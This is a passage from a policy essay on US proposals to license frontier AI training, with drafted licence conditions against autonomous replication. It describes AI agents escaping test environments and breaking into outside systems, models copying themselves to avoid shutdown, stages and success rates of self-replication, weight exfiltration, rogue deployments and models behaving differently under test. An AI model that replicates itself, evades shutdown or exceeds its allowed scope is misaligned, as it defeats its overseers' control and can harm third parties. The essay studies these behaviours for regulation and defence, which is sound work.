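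This complaint partly conflicts with the first, because a rule that nobody could enforce would not protect anyone from competition. It might still burden honest newcomers while dishonest ones ignored it. A high threshold limits that burden, since a company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can probably afford an application. But the threshold would have to stay high, and regulators would be under pressure to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

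Events since 2023 have also raised the worry that officials may use their power to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress makes this charge about the Trump administration's control over releases, which rests on no published criteria. A government that licensed training would have even more influence, because it could stop a company from building a model at all. This is a strong argument against official discretion, so any licensing law would need published criteria and a quick appeal to a court.

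## What the United States licensing proposals would require

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a federal licence for AI developers in September 2023, almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress has still not passed a licensing law. The main bills before it at the end of 2026 would give officials considerable power over the release of frontier models and, in some cases, over their internal use, but none would require a developer to get permission before starting a training run.

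### Early frameworks and the Risk Evaluation Act

Sen. Blumenthal's office published the 2023 plan as a short outline. The plan would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

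The plan would license companies rather than individual models or training runs. A licensed company could presumably train any model as long as it kept its safety programmes in order. The outline does not specify whether a new company would need a licence before its first training run.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that was narrower but more exact about timing. Developers would notify an oversight body before a very large training run and would need a licence before release. The senators wanted to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They did not include loss of control, so the oversight body would have dealt with a model that copied itself only if the model also made one of those attacks easier. Romney introduced a follow-up bill, S. 5616, on 19 December (U.S. Senate, 2024), but it lapsed when that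 Congress ended two weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and no developer could put an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria. The testers would examine training data and weights, search for vulnerabilities and bring in outside evaluators. This requirement is close to a licence to release a model, but a company could still use an untested model in-house.

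The bill treats loss of control much more seriously than the 2024 framework did. It defines loss of control to include a system that disobeys its operators' instructions, goes beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight and shutdown mechanisms. The agents that left OpenAI's test environment would probably meet this definition. The bill also requires a plan for permanent oversight, which must summarize what the tests revealed about self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns against building superintelligence, notes that the plan is due within 360 days and that the options for managing superintelligence include even nationalization.

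Under S. 2938, the government would collect evidence first, and Congress would decide on a fuller licensing system afterwards. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) justifies this order on the grounds that regulatory decisions should rest on empirical testing. That is a fair answer to the objection that officials know too little to license AI, but the process is slow. Even if Congress had passed the bill when the senators introduced it, the plan would not have arrived until around September 2026. The senators were still asking for a vote that month.

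The bill's stated purpose is to "safeguard American citizens", which is narrower than the duty of prevention. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a test that detects a self-copying model protects people everywhere. It would matter if officials had to judge a danger that fell mainly on people in other countries.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. They took the bill from a much longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says ran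 to more than 250 pages. An early commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached".

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers by size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government and regularly report the risks of its internal use. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organization to assess it continuously.

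Under the revenue tests, a company that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would never count as "large", however big its training runs. It would escape the registration, audit and internal-use duties but would still have to report incidents. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, may raise the compute threshold but may not lower it. If more efficient training brought dangerous models below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

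One clause of the bill requires large developers to register, but not to get permission to train. It says a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one. The clause's own fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day. For the 35-day training run in the earlier example, that would come to $350,000, or about a fifth of one per cent of what the chips would cost. A court might also apply the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company that has just become large gets 90 days to register, by which time such a run would be over.

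Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, during which the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it by making a new finding each time.

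Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, about twice the daily cost of the 100,000 chips in the example. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade the order by distilling a suspended model into a new one. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so a rival that distilled the model independently could carry on.

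The Secretary probably could not use Section 8 to stop a training run before it began. "Development" naturally includes training, and a developer counts as a frontier developer once it has started a large enough run, which suggests that an order can interrupt a run already under way. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and the Secretary must find a present or impending catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show for a model nobody has built. The bill also doesn't require notice of planned runs, so the Secretary might not know about a run in time to stop it. A notification law would need to require that notice to be a serious alternative to a licence.

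The U.S. House of Representatives text also sets a very high threshold for an emergency. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition does not exclude victims abroad, which makes the bill more useful for meeting the duty of prevention. But international lawyers consider harm significant even when the damage is well below $1 billion. If an escaped model seemed likely to do $20 million of damage to a foreign hospital, the Secretary could not use emergency powers over it without evidence that far worse harm might follow.

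The duty to report starts much earlier, because the bill treats losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident regardless of the damage. If the bill's duties had been in force in May 2026, OpenAI would arguably have had to tell the government within 72 hours of its staff seeing agents reach the internet. Officials could then have known of the problem about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill also requires companies to report unauthorized "exfiltration" of a model's weights. It never mentions self-replication, but that term would cover a model that copied itself to outside computers.

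The bill's definition of "acceptable" risk mitigation is more worrying for other countries. Verification organizations would judge whether a developer meets this standard, which requires enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so an assessor could weigh large profits and scientific gains in the United States against a danger spread over the whole world and still find the mitigation acceptable. The International Court of Justice accepted in Pulp Mills that economic use and protection need balancing, but the duty to prevent harm exists for the benefit of the other state.

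The July bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain approval as a condition of training a model. So California apparently could not create its own training licence, even though the federal bill contains none. This matters internationally because a federal country can meet its duties through its states or provinces. In Pulp Mills, the Court noted an Argentine province's decree on discharges alongside Uruguay's national rules. Congress could reduce the total care that the United States takes if it overrides state laws without replacing them with equally strict ones.

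### The three proposals of December 2026

Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER reverses the July bill on that point. The revised FRONTIER still sets no binding federal safety standards.

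Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Independent verification organizations would assess an advanced model, and the developer would then need approval to release it. Like any licence that applies only at release, it would not have covered OpenAI's July tests.

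The SAFE AI Act deals with that gap. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That could help the owner of a vandalized foreign website, if the final text lets foreigners sue.

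SAFE would not require a licence for training, but one of its clauses could have some of the same effects. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much of any resource goes into building them. If CAISI capped computation, an obvious resource to limit, a developer could not lawfully start a run above the cap until CAISI changed it. CAISI would set this limit in advance and would not decide on each run individually.

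CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this clause would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track AI systems that develop other AI systems. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace such work deliberately.

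The table compares the main proposals. "None reported" means that the published descriptions of a bill mention no such provision.

| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER, July text | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties depend on revenue and spending | Advanced models | Advanced models | Frontier models |
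| Stage controlled | Release | Registration before development; emergency orders from training onwards | Evaluation, with a power to block | Release | Internal deployment and release |
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Independent verification organizations assess very large developers | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
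| Power to refuse or stop | No sale until the model meets the criteria | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, internal use or deployment | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
| Replication or loss of control | Defines loss of control; oversight plan must cover self-replication | Developers report loss of control and exfiltrated weights; no mention of replication | None reported | None reported | Limits on capability growth; required human oversight |
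| State law | None reported | Overrides new duties in three areas | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Start | Oversight plan within 360 days | Emergency power at once; most duties after about a year | None reported | None reported | Emergency power almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| Status | Awaiting a Senate vote | Introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July | Trahan's text; Obernolte has not joined | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

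The strongest bill has the longest delay, eighteen months, which is enough time for about fifteen consecutive runs like the one in the earlier example. The emergency power would cover that period, but officials would be using it before they had standards or resident testers to help them judge what was dangerous.

Pressure for a licence to train has been weak even among supporters of regulation. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal and external deployment, but did not ask that developers be required to get permission before training. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting only before public release.

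All these proposals face a difficult route through Congress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026) described three Senate plans without a timetable in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*: Kennedy's, Hawley's and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Reuters reported that month that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was in talks with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Hashim and colleagues found three serious bills in December, none of them a Senate compromise.

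The proposals also have little time left. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

### Approval without a statute

Without waiting for Congress, the executive branch created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, through Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the official clearance for a broad launch, reported on 8 July, made government approval of releases a formal practice. An accord followed in September, with deadlines in December. Under one of these, Hashim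 and colleagues report, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

This arguably counts as a licensing system. The International Law Commission lets a state give permission in whatever form it prefers, and a telephone call might be enough. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for twelve days because officials asked it to. That delay gave a foreign government worried about the model more protection than a strict but unenforced statute would have.

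OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law, so the system controls only companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. Those are probably not the companies that most need controlling. ARI's coalition makes the same complaint about the industry's voluntary commitments, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". If the voluntary accord is the only basis for the December deadline, a developer could miss it without breaking the law.

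Approval by request also sets no standard. The administration published no criteria for clearing GPT-5.6, so another developer cannot tell whether its model needs clearance, what tests it must pass or how long a decision will take. Foreign governments cannot tell whether officials looked for risks abroad. A president can also end the practice without Congress, whereas officials would have to keep applying a statute until Congress changed it.

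The practice may also be vulnerable in American courts. LawAI criticizes the government for using possibly questionable powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. It wants legislation as soon as possible. Making the voluntary review compulsory under an old statute would be risky, because the Supreme Court held in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Control over the whole frontier AI industry would surely qualify.

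The informal approvals are therefore some evidence of vigilance, but the duty of prevention, as formulated in Pulp Mills, also requires rules, which the approvals do not provide.

The July FRONTIER text would have ended some of this practice. Under it, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8, and a company could sue over restrictions imposed in other ways. A genuine request might still be lawful, since the company could decline it. But officials could no longer pressure a developer over a catastrophic danger without a written finding or, initially, a preliminary determination.

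### Free speech, competition and overreach

Under the First Amendment, American courts presume against prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication. Requiring a licence to release model weights somewhat resembles one. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision. A company that wanted to post its weights without permission would still cite Bernstein. The Cato Institute has identified free expression as an aspect of the Great American AI Act that deserves closer study.

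Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read code to learn from it, but people don't read a model's trillion numbers for ideas. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A licence could pass the same test if it depended on whether a model can break into computers or escape control. It would probably fail if it depended on the opinions the model expresses, as China's assessments partly do.

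A licence to train would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than MONITOR's licence to release, because a training run publishes nothing and stopping one is less like censorship. A developer could reply that speakers need tools, and that the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983. But that tax singled out the press, while a limit on computation would apply equally to a model for writing essays and one for designing proteins. I think the limit would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

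If releasing a model is speech, the licensing procedure would matter too. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a short time limit, a prompt decision by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. The July FRONTIER text puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing. But no court may review a provisional order before it becomes final, unless the company argues that the statute itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company could be silenced for 45 days on a preliminary judgment before any judge could review the facts, so the limit on court review would be the clause most likely to be struck down.

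The objection with the most political weight concerns competition with China. Solender quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation". In the post that called AI takeover a hoax, Trump added that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese rules that require companies to file their algorithms before launching many public services. The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER text also apply only to companies that have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, which can afford an auditor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte stressed the bill's focus on the largest developers and most advanced models.

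Delay would hurt AI companies more than paperwork would. Under MONITOR, a backlog at the regulator could hold up every American release while foreign competitors sold theirs, so the bill would need a firm deadline for decisions. Companies might also move training abroad if only the United States controlled it. That is a good reason to seek similar rules in other countries, but it does not justify having no rules at home, because a state's duty to prevent harm does not depend on how careful other states are.

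Critics of overreach can point to several provisions. S. 2938 would have officials consider nationalization, the July FRONTIER text would give one cabinet member the final say over emergency orders, and SAFE would let an agency limit how fast an industry improves its products. That would be a lot of power to justify with a disaster that has not happened. Sexton concedes that the catastrophic effects are still theoretical but replies that the capabilities, especially in hacking, already exist. Americans also accept that government may regulate dangerous products before they reach the market.

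A stronger reply is that officials are already holding back models, under fewer restraints than any of these bills would place on them. No law required the government to give reasons or hold a hearing when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The July FRONTIER text would require the Secretary to put the evidence for a final order in writing, publish the order with any necessary redactions and defend it before a federal court in Washington. A company afraid of political favouritism should find that process safer than an informal request. The protection would be incomplete, since the court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges often defer to the government on technical questions.

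## Writing licence conditions against autonomous replication

The July FRONTIER text does not mention self-replication, and the Risk Evaluation Act would only require officials to report on it. An authority that licensed frontier training would therefore have to write its own conditions, deciding what to test, how many trials to require, and what to restrict in case the tests miss something.

### The stages of replication

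To replicate, a model must obtain computers to run on, obtain a copy of its own weights, and set up the software that turns the weights into a working agent. The copy must then keep running after people start looking for it. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests these abilities separately in 20 evaluations. In one task the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another buy computing time from a cloud provider.

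Testing each stage of replication separately shows where a model fails, but a high average score can mislead because replication requires success at every stage. If a model succeeded 60 per cent of the time at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13). Being able to retry a failed stage would raise that rate, but a model that always failed at one stage would never replicate, however well it did at the others.

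### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A model can spread beyond its developer's computers only if it is able to replicate, tries to, and finds a way out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) separates these factors into means, motive and opportunity. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, though it expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

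A licence should deal separately with a model's ability, tendency and opportunity to replicate because each needs different evidence. To measure ability, testers tell the model to replicate and give it as much help as they can. To measure tendency, they give it ordinary work and never mention replication. Opportunity depends on the developer's computers and permissions, which an inspector can check without running the model. If a licence said only that the model must not pose an unacceptable risk of replication, a developer could respond to alarming ability scores by giving an assurance that the model was well behaved.

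The evidence on models' tendency to replicate is the thinnest. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude, each on its own virtual machine, had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating code. The code did not contain the model, so this was not autonomous replication, but the experiment suggests that agents may turn to copying as a tactic in a dispute about something else.

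Apollo Research argues that measures of a system's abilities and tendencies are too immature to govern by, and would start with where people use the system, what tools it has and what permissions it holds. For permissions, it applies the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. This approach suits a duty of due diligence because a developer has more control over its own network than over what a model learns, so a government can reasonably demand more of the developer on network security.

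### What the replication tests have found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress towards autonomous replication with 11 RepliBench evaluations. The best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The tasks are simplified. AISI thought the models of that time unlikely to replicate in real conditions, but several generations have appeared since then.

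Two papers from Fudan University in Shanghai made stronger claims. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 9 of 10, and neither refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own server by mistake. However, the researchers started each model in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with enough chips for two copies. The model had to work out how to start a second copy, which could take more than 30 steps, but it did not have to steal or buy anything.

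*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task than the earlier paper. Each system had to log in to a target device, transfer its files, install the model and start the agent software. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one with only 14 billion parameters. The researchers mostly chose open-weight models because a copied agent that depends on a company's servers stops when the company turns them off.

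The 2025 set-up still left out much of the difficulty of autonomous replication. The researchers told the systems to replicate, gave them a target they could reach, and ran everything in containers, which are isolated software environments, on a single server. They also reported cases in which a system copied itself without instruction after discovering, during unrelated work, that people meant to shut it down. Those cases are relevant to whether systems tend to replicate unprompted, but the researchers had designed the scenario to test for this.

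The samples are also small, at ten trials per model. The paper reports that success rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. But a model that succeeds once in ten trials could have a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, and one that succeeds seven times could have a rate as low as 35 per cent. Larger models are probably better at replicating, but these two results alone do not establish it.

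The newest experiments test whether models small enough to run on household devices can copy themselves. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), written for Anthropic, reports that models of up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) describes the test. The researchers placed a self-copying program on one of eight simulated Android devices, and GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

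Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because the researchers' own software launched the program, instructed it to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The researchers largely concede this, and Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they treat the results as an upper bound. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. A replicator that slow would be bad at hacking, although it could be hard to eradicate.

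Developers' safety reports are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents of the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". A regulator cannot derive a success rate for replication from these ratings.

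Zhou and Freeman found that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also replicate in simplified tests. A licence that required a frontier model to fail such a test would therefore stop almost every new training run. It makes more sense to test whether the model can get past the protections the developer actually uses.

### A draft of the conditions

A licence could contain the following conditions:

1. Before training, the licensee files the score it expects the model to reach at each stage of replication.
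2. The licensee tests the model before first letting it use tools outside an isolated test, every week during later training, and at the end. Each test includes 300 attempts to get a working copy out of a mock-up of the licensee's own training environment.
3. The model has no network connection except those on an approved list, and cannot start computing jobs beyond a fixed quota without a named person's approval.
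4. The licensee limits who can copy the weights and how much data can leave the machines that hold them.
5. If the model escapes the mock-up once, or tries to replicate when nobody has told it to, training stops until the authority lets it resume.
6. The licensee obtains fresh permission before internal deployment.
7. The licensee reports any breach of the network, job or weight limits within 72 hours, whether or not it did damage.

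The numbers are illustrative, and an authority would have to adjust them as it learned more.

### Forecasts and tests

The licensee would file a forecast containing results from its earlier and smaller models, the computation it plans to use, and a range of likely scores. This lets officials set suitable safeguards before the model exists. The forecast can fail because abilities may jump suddenly, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own analysis. Developers also have an incentive to forecast low. The authority could discourage this by comparing each forecast with the later test results and requiring more frequent tests from a developer whose models keep exceeding the range.

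At each checkpoint, the licensee would file the full record of every trial, including the instructions, the tools and the time allowed. The most common failure is that the tests become too easy for the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found a similar weakness in the company's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the relevant tests were too easy, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. An authority could not grant a licence based on the opinions of the applicant's staff, though a survey may be a sensible stopgap inside a company.

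The authority would therefore need its own tests and the means to keep making them harder. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would have the government's testing centre develop methods with the companies whose models it tests. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but a developer that helps write a test may also learn how to train a model to pass it.

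Testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of them, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI has ended the practice. The licence's limits on network access should cover every outside tester, including government testers.

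### What a clean result proves

Suppose the licence required only 60 attempts at escape, and the model failed all of them. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^60. For a rate of 5 per cent, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. By the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, a result that unlikely is just enough to rule out a 5 per cent rate. To find the highest rate that the trials cannot rule out, set the chance equal to 5 per cent:

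(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.9 per cent

A model that escaped nearly one time in twenty could therefore still pass. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. AISI usually runs each task ten times, and a model that failed all ten might still have a true success rate of 26 per cent.

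Three hundred trials are affordable. If each took two hours, 25 copies of the test running side by side would finish in a day.

Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how often the model gets a chance to escape. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. An event that rare has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 300 trials, but a company that runs agents millions of times should expect to see it. Tests can catch a model that escapes often, but protecting against rare escapes requires limiting the model's opportunities to escape.

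The calculation also assumes that the testers drew out the model's best performance. If they used vague instructions or poor tools, the 1 per cent limit may not hold when the model has better ones. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also matched the old version's performance using only about 13 per cent as much text. A licensee should have to show that it made a comparable effort, and the authority should be free to repeat the trials with better tools.

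The trials must also be independent. If the licensee ran 30 trials on each of ten network layouts, and the model broke a given layout either every time or never, the 300 trials would count as only ten, and the limit would return to 26 per cent. Memory is another source of dependence. In Anthropic's experiments with small models, success at setting up a copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Wiping the memory before each trial satisfies the formula but underestimates how often agents succeed when they can leave notes, as OpenAI's did on the package server. The licensee should therefore run a separate set of trials in which notes survive.

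A developer could also test repeatedly and file only the best result. If a model's true rate were 5 per cent, a developer who ran 15 batches of 60 would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch. The licence should therefore require developers to register each batch before running it. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

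### Limits on networks, computing jobs and weights

For the network condition, the licensee would file a map of every connection between the model's environment and anything outside it, with a reason for each. Before each batch of training or tests, it would also run an automatic check that tries to reach the internet and should fail, and file the results.

The check is necessary because people make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins during tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. This false information probably made matters worse, since a model that believes the machines around it are simulated has less reason to leave them alone. An approved connection can also fail, as OpenAI's package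 server did. A short list of approved connections leaves engineers fewer to defend, but cannot make any of them perfectly safe.

The limit on computing jobs guards against an agent copying itself inside the company. An agent that can start jobs on the developer's chips could run copies of itself there without stealing any weights. The licensee would file each agent's permissions and quota, and regularly submit a record matching every job on its chips to a named person. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways an agent might start a rogue deployment, and found broad permissions and some cloud jobs outside the company's monitoring.

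Requiring human approval for every job would also fail, because research agents may start thousands of jobs a day and an engineer who has to approve them all will soon stop reading the requests. A quota is easier to enforce, with a person deciding only on requests that exceed it. The quota must cover all of a developer's agents together, because they could otherwise pool many small allowances.

Limits on outgoing data can make the weights of a frontier model very slow to steal. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes. If no more than 50 gigabytes could leave the machines each day, a thief who used the whole allowance would still need 100 days. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving so much data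 across a monitored network would probably attract attention. The licensee would file a list of everyone who can copy the weights, records of outgoing data, and a report from outside specialists who had tried to steal a harmless file of the same size.

This protection is weaker for smaller models. A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 13 gigabytes, which would fit easily within one day's allowance. The licence should therefore set a lower daily limit for small models that a developer makes from a large one. The licence cannot protect weights that the developer publishes, and it does not apply to companies that train below the compute threshold. Anyone can already download the small models in Anthropic's experiments, so a government would need other measures against them, such as better security for household devices.

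### The pause and permission for internal deployment

When a test triggers the pause, the licensee would file the complete record of the test, preserve the version of the model that produced it, and confirm that the model no longer has access to tools. The licence must specify in advance which result triggers the pause. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's biological-risk scores rise a little with each model while nobody outside the company knows what score would cross the next threshold. A developer that can decide afterwards which result is alarming will find it hard to stop a run when idle chips cost millions of dollars a day.

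A strict trigger will also stop some runs that pose little danger. A model with a true escape rate of only 0.1 per cent would have about a 26 per cent chance of escaping at least once in 300 trials. A single escape still matters because it proves that a route exists. The authority could require the developer to close the route and then run 3,000 fresh trials before resuming. If the developer instead trained the model until it stopped taking that route, the model might pass the test and then find another way out, which would be worse than stopping a low-risk run. The fresh trials should therefore use layouts that the model has not encountered in training.

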